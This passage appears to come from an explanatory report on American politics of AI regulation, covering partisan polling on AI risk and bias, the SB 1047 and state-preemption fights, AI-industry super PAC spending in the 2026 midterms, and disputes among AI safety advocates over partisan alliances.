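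Republicans did not clearly object more to the bias audits than to the broader rules. Allowing for sampling error, the gap between the parties could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.12 points on audits and from 0.34 to 0.89 on the rules, so the ranges mostly overlap. The gap was also about 0.73 points on whether government should regulate AI at all, and 1.72 on a universal basic income. This looks like the parties' ordinary disagreement about the role of government, with little sign of a special Republican hostility to civil-rights measures. The question about "safe, robust, and fair" systems also combined the concerns of both communities, so an official who shared only one community's concerns could not express that.

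Officials' party made no significant difference to their views on stricter data-privacy rules, which 80 percent supported. It also made no significant difference to their views on banning police use of face recognition, which more officials opposed than supported. Such a ban is a leading demand of many civil-rights campaigners. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so the survey could have missed modest gaps between the parties.

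Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of what AI will do. The only two significant differences were that Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about AI's effects on physical health and on quality of life. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16, but the change was not statistically significant, and the two surveys questioned different people.

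### Safety and bias in AI products

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey that asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans what matters to them when they choose an AI service. Respondents rated several features from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). "Safety" meant measures to stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content. "Bias mitigation" meant efforts to find and reduce bias and to treat different groups fairly.

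Americans cared almost equally about safety and reducing bias, with average ratings of 5.65 and 5.54. Germans' averages were 5.29 and 4.75. In the two countries combined, people on the left rated both features somewhat higher than people on the right, and supporters of the Democrats or the German Greens rated them higher than other people.

Among Americans, neither party nor ideology was significantly associated with how important people considered safety. The researchers estimated that, other things being equal, the most conservative Americans would rate safety about 0.2 points lower than the most liberal on a seven-point scale, but would rate reducing bias about 0.7 points lower. Although 0.7 points is a small gap, this is some of the best evidence that ideology divides people more over bias than over safety. American women rated safety 0.69 points higher than men with the same politics,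 and reducing bias about 0.5 points higher, so sex mattered about as much as ideology.

Americans who strongly supported free speech valued AI safety measures as much as other Americans did, even though libertarians might be expected to dislike any filtering of what an AI can say. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think a machine's output deserves the same protection as human speech.

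The survey asked about products rather than laws, so a conservative could want a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb and still oppose a law requiring such refusals. "Safety" in the survey also did not cover losing control of AI, so the results can't show who fears extinction. The American respondents were volunteers on a paid survey site, and the researchers matched them to the population by age, sex and party.

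### What divides the parties in polls

National polls cover more subjects and are more recent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, and its *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports on one from June 2025. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI is for society. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* includes a question about the end of the human race. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (2026) gives its results on jobs by party. The table lists the answers by the size of the gap between the parties.

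| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Pew Research Center, 2025 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| AI will have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 37% | 43% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 37% | 46% | YouGov |
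| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% | Pew Research Center, 2026 |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI (workers only) | 32% | 50% | The Brighter Side of News |

Democrats were more worried than Republicans about extinction, contrary to the stereotype. But YouGov asked about "a technology", so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

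Many people in both parties worry that AI will take jobs, though Democrats worry more. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 percent of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78 percent of liberals, 65 percent of moderates and 56 percent of conservatives expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, voters described their concerns in their own words, and job loss was a top concern for Republicans, Democrats and independents. Neither catastrophic-risk advocates nor civil-rights advocates have made job loss their central cause. A politician who wants to reach voters of both parties would probably do better to talk about jobs than about superintelligence or biased software.

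Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, as do 65 percent of Americans overall, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. People who want more regulation can still disagree about particular rules, as the survey of local officials showed.

### Race and sex

In Pew Research Center's February survey, some of the groups that civil-rights advocates defend were less pessimistic about AI than white adults. Forty-three percent of white adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 36 percent of Hispanic, 35 percent of Black and 24 percent of Asian adults. Party can't explain why Black adults were less negative than white adults, because Black Americans mostly vote for Democrats, who are more negative about AI than Republicans. Black adults were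 more often unsure (18 percent, compared with 12 percent of white adults), which accounts for part of the difference.

A question about AI's overall effect doesn't measure how much people worry about discrimination. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) review earlier research in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and call race an inconsistent predictor of attitudes to AI. In one study, Black respondents worried more than white respondents about AI increasing discrimination based on health risks. Another study found no difference between the two groups' trust in predictive policing, software that forecasts crime. Race made no significant difference among the local officials either, but only 114 of those who gave their race were not white.

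Prominent people may also be poor guides to the opinions of the groups they belong to. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 members of the public with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The women and people of color on the list often held different views from women and people of color in the public. The list included 43 founders and chief executives, so the finding doesn't show that civil-rights advocates in particular hold different views from their groups.

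Differences between men and women are more consistent. In February, women were half as likely as men to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (11 percent against 22), and more likely to think it is advancing too fast (68 percent against 58). These gaps are larger than the party gap on whether AI will harm society. In the CBS News poll, however, 65 percent of both men and women expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Women in the general public are keener than men to slow AI down, although men outnumber women among catastrophic-risk advocates.

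### Whether the parties are moving apart

Each year since 2023, between 50 and 52 percent of adults have told Pew Research Center that they are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. According to Mahoning Matters (2025), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2025, while Republicans became less worried, leaving the two parties about equally concerned.

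Republicans and Democrats have switched places on which party is more skeptical of the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in that ability. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61 and 74 percent. The parties' views of AI companies, which had been almost the same, also diverged. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows distrust of the companies falling from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rising from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats.

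The change of president is the most likely explanation for the first reversal, because people tend to trust a government run by their own party. It may also explain part of the second, since several technology leaders now support Trump. Democrats who lost confidence in federal regulators after 2024 may still want the same rules as before.

Opinions of AI itself now differ by party too. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 53 percent of Republican voters viewed AI favorably, while 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavorably. If this continues, Democrats may become the party more worried about every kind of AI risk. That would differ from the division between the two communities, each of which worries about a different danger.

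### How the wording changes the answer

Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the question asked. In YouGov's survey, 41 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI off their list, and this group made up a quarter of all voters polled.

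These answers are consistent. People can be concerned about something they think improbable, and they can say so without giving up any other concern, whereas ranking issues makes them choose between AI and, for example, the cost of living. Some may also say that extinction is "likely" without believing it, or may think that voting can't prevent it. An advocate who describes extinction from AI as a widespread fear and a skeptic who says that voters hardly care about AI can therefore both be right. Neither figure is much help in predicting how legislators will vote or where campaign money will go.

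Poll results also depend on how many answers voters can choose from. When Fox News asked which party would handle AI better, 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. In an NBC News poll a month earlier, 20 percent preferred the Republicans and 19 percent the Democrats, while 24 percent saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most voters evidently have no firm opinion but will pick a party when offered only two choices.

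Broad categories can make the parties look more alike than they are. The University of Wisconsin's figures combine everyone who called AI "somewhat", "mostly" or "very" risky. About 85 percent of people fall into that group, which leaves little room for a gap between the parties. The totals could match even if most Republicans answered "somewhat" and most Democrats answered "very".

How a survey names the regulator can affect the result. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, Tech Brew (2025) reported. Eleven months later, 61 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so. Republican trust on the second question had risen since 2024, so the difference between the surveys may not reflect a loss of trust. The earlier survey also asked about the European Union and China,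 which probably led some people who are critical of Washington to answer out of patriotism.

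## Who sides with whom over AI regulation

Legislators' votes and donors' choices of candidate show who works with whom more clearly than polls do. Voters can tell a pollster that they worry about jobs, bias and extinction all at once, but a legislator has to vote for or against a particular bill, and a donor has to pick a candidate. These choices show less about what anyone believes, because people often support the same bill for unrelated reasons.

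People who share an ideology should agree across many different votes, but allies on one AI bill may be opponents on the next. If Congress considered a bill to cancel state AI laws, a catastrophic-risk advocate might oppose it because some states have passed safety rules and Congress hasn't. A civil-rights lawyer might oppose it because federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, and a conservative might oppose it because she wants states to govern themselves. Judged by that bill alone, the three would seem to belong to one camp, but the conservative would probably disagree with the other two about auditing hiring software for bias.

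If the usual picture of two camps were right, catastrophic-risk advocates would mostly side with libertarians and technology investors against the left. Four contests between 2024 and 2026 test this prediction.

### A map with six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated after the November elections, divides American AI politics into the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists and pragmatists. The pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Kate Gage, who wrote the guide, runs its publisher, the Higher Ground Institute. The institute's sister organization, Higher Ground Labs, invests in campaign technology for Democrats and progressives.

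AI populists, Gage writes, start from the question of who has power, while the other factions start from what AI is. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs as real harms and also as a way to recruit people to a larger campaign against concentrated wealth. Their main demand is a moratorium on new data centers, which they hope would force politicians to negotiate wider rules. Some prefer a "token tax" as a way to bring AI companies to the table. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.)

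In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun said she thinks public anger about AI will continue until people feel they will share in its gains. People have mostly expressed that anger through protests and votes against data centers, but someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and someone else shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data center.

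MAGA populists, named after President Trump's slogan, share many of these worries from the right. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, they fear that AI will displace American workers, give a tiny elite unaccountable power and harm families and local communities. They favor limits on children's access to chatbots and on building data centers. Their proposals on jobs are vaguer, since any remedy would probably involve telling employers what to do, which Republicans usually oppose. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is one of the best-known MAGA populists.

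Other classifications are simpler. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI triad dialogue across differences* divides the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics, and its panel had one speaker for each, including Amba Kak of AI Now. An older essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, distinguishes people worried about far-future risks, people worried about today's chatbots and deepfakes, and people with commercial and military motives. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins with the Extropians' mailing list, so it groups people more by their intellectual origins than by their political positions.

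Right-wing populists have no obvious place in either three-part map, since they may distrust AI companies as much as Kak does but agree with her on little else. They fit better into the six factions that Gage describes, but Gage's map comes from a progressive organization, which may explain why she describes the AI populists so sympathetically. She also sorts groups by their statements and donors without estimating how many people belong to each. Neither Gage nor the Berkman Klein Center gives libertarians their own group, although libertarians have taken several sides in the fights over regulation.

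### SB 1047 in California

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules, and the bill would have legally protected employees who reported dangers.

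California's best-known bill on catastrophic risk had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and another was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against poverty and corporate power. The third was Encode Justice, a youth group that Sneha Revanur started in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software. She feared that the software would be biased against Black defendants, so Encode Justice began with the same cause as the AI ethics community.

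The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047, as did Elon Musk, who had his own AI company. After legislators adopted some of its amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, a feminist civil-rights group, urged Governor Newsom to sign it.

The Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI Now neither sponsored SB 1047 nor led the opposition to it. The bill had no provisions on discrimination. Automated decisions about people were the subject of a separate bill that year, AB 2930, which failed in the legislature in August. The women's organization and the youth group, both concerned with equal rights, supported SB 1047, but civil-rights advocates as a whole did not take a side.

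Opponents of SB 1047 included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Several prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, also opposed it, as did the AI scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account from the bill's supporters, calls the Andreessen Horowitz campaign confrontational and dishonest. It adds that the firm was only one of several major opponents and may not have had the most political influence.

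Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 also fought over polls. Astral Codex Ten accuses opponents of asking Californians a loaded question, which described the bill as hurting innovation and creating a bureaucracy. Supporters then worked with people from the other side on fairer wording, and in that poll, more Californians favored the bill than opposed it. Most people were hearing about the bill for the first time from the pollster, so a few words could change their answer.

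Both houses of California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047 by large margins, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, so it would miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and burden large ones put to harmless uses. Almost everyone who decided whether the bill became law was a Democrat, so "left against right" describes the dispute poorly. Grouping catastrophic-risk advocates with libertarians is also inaccurate, because those advocates sponsored the bill and some of its loudest opponents were investors who believe in free markets.

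California and New York passed narrower laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Revanur told Qureshi in a separate interview that a skeptic could dismiss the laws' immediate effect, because many companies were already submitting such plans voluntarily. She values the laws mainly because they give states practice at regulating AI.

### The charge that safety rules protect large companies

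The tech right says that companies and donors who ask for AI safety rules are seeking regulatory capture. According to Gage, the tech right's main campaign network believes that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen made the same argument using an economist's story about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons, bootleggers wanted it because they sold illegal liquor, and the bootleggers got rich. In his version, sincere catastrophic-risk advocates are the Baptists and the heads of AI companies are the bootleggers.

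Safety laws can favor large companies because a fixed compliance cost takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue loses 10 percent of it, while a company with $10 billion loses 0.05 percent. The larger company may be glad to pay if the law drives the smaller one out of business. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that government license the most capable models, a system that established companies could have complied with more easily than newcomers.

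Legislators can spare small companies much of the burden of AI regulation by setting a threshold. Under SB 1047, a company with $50 million in revenue would have had no obligations unless it spent twice that on training a single model. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it favored incumbents. OpenAI's president has since become one of the biggest donors to the campaign against state AI laws.

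The tech right's argument is stronger when applied to startups that build on other companies' models. If Meta feared being sued over what strangers did with its free models, it might stop releasing them, which would hurt every startup that relied on them. A threshold doesn't fully solve this, because it exempts the startup but not its supplier. Wiener amended the bill so that developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, but they would still have had some responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Someone who thinks freely available models could help cause a catastrophe would consider that responsibility a benefit.

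Anthropic is the tech right's favorite example of regulatory capture, because it supports rules that resemble what it already does. Such rules would cost its competitors more. That is a reason to read its proposals carefully, but a company can profit from a rule that also benefits the public, as seat belt makers do. Catastrophic-risk advocates now turn the accusation around, saying that the real capture would be a weak federal law that cancels stronger state laws.

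### Preemption and the vote of 99 to 1

Congress can pass laws that override state laws, which is called preemption. Technology companies complain that fifty sets of AI rules would be expensive to follow and that the strictest state's rules would in effect apply to the whole country. Their opponents reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace the state laws that preemption would cancel.

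In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Gage describes the ban's opponents as a "horseshoe" coalition, in which the two ends of the political spectrum come close together. They included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left and, on the right, Hawley, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senator Rand Paul, the best-known libertarian in Congress. More than 290 state legislators also objected.

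Both communities that warn about AI opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation. Opponents included the Leadership Conference, which had helped to draft the civil-rights principles of 2014, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Paul's opposition shows how libertarian principles can conflict, since libertarians may welcome less regulation but object to Washington overruling the states to achieve it.

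On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins, sponsored the amendment. The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, but withdrew from it, partly to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. Without that deal the moratorium could not pass, and Cruz voted to remove it too.

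Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed. In December Trump signed the executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order can make a state law expensive to defend, but only Congress or a court can cancel one, and New York's governor signed the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, later that month. Sanders and Schneier (2026) therefore overstate the order's power when they write, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that it "neutered" the states by ordering the administration to sue them and withhold federal funds. They are more convincing when they argue that the order clarified where each faction stood, since Trump had sided with the industry against part of his own movement.

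Catastrophic-risk advocates then split with a possible ally, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, over a federal bill she drafted. The bill offered new safety rules in exchange for preempting many state laws on AI development. Leicht, in *The flood*, thinks the safety gains were real and the trade worth considering. Prominent AI safety groups rejected the bill outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First campaign network, ran ads against Trahan. The ads left out the bill's safety rules and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings.

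A group on the catastrophic-risk side had made civil rights one of its main public arguments. It may have believed the argument, or chosen it because it was more persuasive than warnings about superintelligence. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force but set no binding federal safety standards.

Alliances differ on other issues. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has sought common ground with libertarian Republicans on AI surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). On children's safety, Gage notes that some groups want websites to check users' ages, while the Center for Democracy and Technology considers this a threat to privacy. The center joined Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group, in a letter against age checks. Both supporters and opponents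 of business regulation signed the letter, which suggests that alliances do not simply follow ideology.

### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

Most AI money in the midterm elections went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The table shows the three factions that paid for campaigns.

| | Tech right | Catastrophic-risk advocates | AI populists |
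|---|---|---|---|
| Main groups | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions, Democratic donors |
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law | Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates |
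| November results | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and a Florida district | Democrats won; most Republicans lost | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and the Brockmans (Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president) gave another $25 million. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic ruled out using its money on elections, so its connection to the campaign ads is indirect. The donation still helps the network, because if Anthropic pays for other work, other donors' money can go to candidates.

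Gage uses a count of $72.3 million in spending by AI super PACs, with $27.9 million from the tech right and $44.4 million from the other two factions, which support stronger AI rules. Much of those two factions' money came from people who work at AI companies. In an earlier edition of Gage's guide, the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance was an OpenAI employee. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Neither count covers everything the industry raised. Meta's network, which concentrates on state politics, had collected more than $110 million.

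The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, faced seven other candidates. Supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Consider supporting Alex Bores* that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from regulating AI. They complained that the ads against him never mentioned AI safety but attacked him for having worked at Palantir, even though Palantir sponsored one of the groups that made this attack.

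Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent $21.3 million supporting Bores, according to Gage, and a Leading the Future affiliate spent $8.2 million opposing him. (Sledge reports $21.3 million as the two main networks' combined spending for and against him, but the amounts Gage lists for each group add up to that figure for the pro-Bores spending alone.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent.

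Bores had 2.6 times as much money behind him as the industry spent against him, but his advantage falls to about 1.2 to 1 if Michael Bloomberg's money is added to the industry's. Bloomberg, a former mayor for whom Lasher had worked, put about $10 million into a group supporting Lasher, with no stated reason related to AI. Leading the Future showed that it could help defeat one author of an AI law, but Lasher also supported such laws and, as Stan notes, campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not reject the cause.

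After the primaries, the AI groups became cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. According to press reports, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by the network also lost in Montana and North Carolina, and it finished with more than $20 million unspent.

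In one Florida district, the usual party alignments were reversed. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Public First, which has one arm for each party, was trying to build support among Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Of the five Republicans Gage lists as Public First's candidates, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First's winning Democrats included Wiener, who will take Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco.

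The AI populists claimed the best record, with all 11 of their targets defeated. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both populist groups opposed him, so the targets were ten different people, nine of them Republicans.

Those results are hard to interpret because the Democrats had an exceptionally good year. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they took both houses of Congress and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Gage reports that they flipped more than 40 House seats and warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

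Her list gives results for 18 Republican candidates in these contests. AI groups of one kind or another had supported 11 of them, and ten lost. The other seven had only opposition from AI groups, and all seven lost. Republicans did about equally badly whether AI groups had supported them or only opposed them. The list leaves out safe seats and is too short for a proper test, but it gives no sign that AI spending decided much in November. A group that attacks vulnerable members of an unpopular party will seem powerful even if its ads change no votes.

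White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for the cryptocurrency and AI industries in the first twelve competitive races called. Her total combines the two industries, and cryptocurrency's backers spent far more than AI's, so it can't show the effect of AI money alone.

Votes on data centers are easier to interpret because local ballot measures have no party label. The industry lost 40 of 41 such measures in ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage reports that about three quarters of Democrats and nearly two thirds of Republicans oppose a data center nearby. AI populists and MAGA populists both want to stop data centers, often because of electricity prices, but construction unions want the jobs. A voter can oppose a nearby data center without wanting any law on AI models, so these results are weak evidence about support for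 either community's main cause.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February. They said more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

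The signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity are exaggerated. The two could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings and still disagree about whether the warnings are true. An accelerationist might sign because he thinks the company uses fear to get favorable rules, and a catastrophic-risk advocate because she thinks it should stop.

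The statement also set the center against a former ally. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic gave the bill cautious support. In the midterms Anthropic was the largest funder on the side of stronger rules. The center's new position aligned it with accelerationists against Anthropic, the main corporate backer of AI safety legislation, but only on whether Anthropic is safe.

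Tegmark had described this division a year before in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. People on both sides, including Amodei and Altman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 Tegmark's institute organized another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed. Tegmark also invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies, but none of them signed.

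Tegmark thinks the people who won't support such a ban tend to prefer voluntary commitments and self-regulation, while its supporters want binding safety standards like those for medicines. He admits that an employer is an imperfect guide to someone's position, since one employee at a leading company told him that only career concerns had kept him from signing. In Tegmark's account, the side closest to the companies is also closest to the libertarian preference for self-regulation. Anthropic complicates this account, since it has supported state safety laws and given money to a group that campaigns for more.

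### Whether partisan allies help or hurt

Catastrophic-risk advocates disagree about whether to accept help from strong partisans. Many fear that if Democrats make AI safety their cause, Republicans will oppose it on principle. *AI politics polarization and chaos*, a LessWrong post, predicts that political identity will increasingly determine what people think of AI. The usual cautionary example is climate change, on which Democrats and Republicans once held fairly similar views. The gap between them widened as politicians took sides.

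In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (November 30, 2026), the LessWrong writer garrison argues that the fear of polarization is misplaced when a cause is already popular. A politician who adopts such a cause becomes more popular and does it no harm. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on the deployment of federal forces in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which track license plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed. Garrison wants to fund groups on both sides because many of the largest audiences are partisan and only more public attention is likely to move Trump.

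The tariff example is weaker than it looks because investors and Democrats were pushing Trump in the same direction. Financial markets fell sharply after he announced his tariffs in April 2025. Investors would probably oppose a pause in AI development, and garrison himself expects it to be very hard to get Trump to do anything Trump thinks will hurt the stock market. It is also unclear how firmly voters hold their views on AI safety. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, and people can oppose data centers without having a settled opinion on laws for AI models. A party leader can more easily change people's minds on a subject they have thought little about.

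A reader of Transformer made the opposite case, that a purely left-wing movement will not influence a right-wing administration. He thinks right-wing populists would respond to the prospect of mass unemployment, or of permanent dependence on government payments, if someone described it in their terms. He also thinks AI safety should not look to them like another progressive cause.

Humans First, a populist group that says it speaks for conservatives and Trump's base, shows how difficult this is. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a front for effective altruists and says they recruited a correspondent from Bannon's program to disguise a left-wing censorship project. The article is openly hostile, and even if people from AI safety circles did set up the group, its conservative supporters could still be sincere. But the attack reveals a risk that garrison does not consider when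 he argues that groups will rarely refuse money from a donor who also funds the other side. A group that accepts the money can lose influence when its opponents find out where it came from. One source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any access to the White House.

AI safety advocates also disagree over whether to seek a mass movement. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they have mostly worked behind the scenes, but some now want to copy the climate movement's broad public campaigns. The article followed a security alert at OpenAI's San Francisco offices over a threat that authorities linked to a member of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, both condemned violence. Unlike a small circle of policy experts, a mass movement can't choose its members or its words, so the public may remember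 it for its least careful members.

The Democratic victory has changed the choice advocates face. Democrats will control which bills reach the floor from January 2027, and several of the new members are indebted to AI safety or AI populist groups. But Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill, so a federal AI law needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. An advocate who works only with Democrats could get a hearing for almost any bill and still fail to get it signed.
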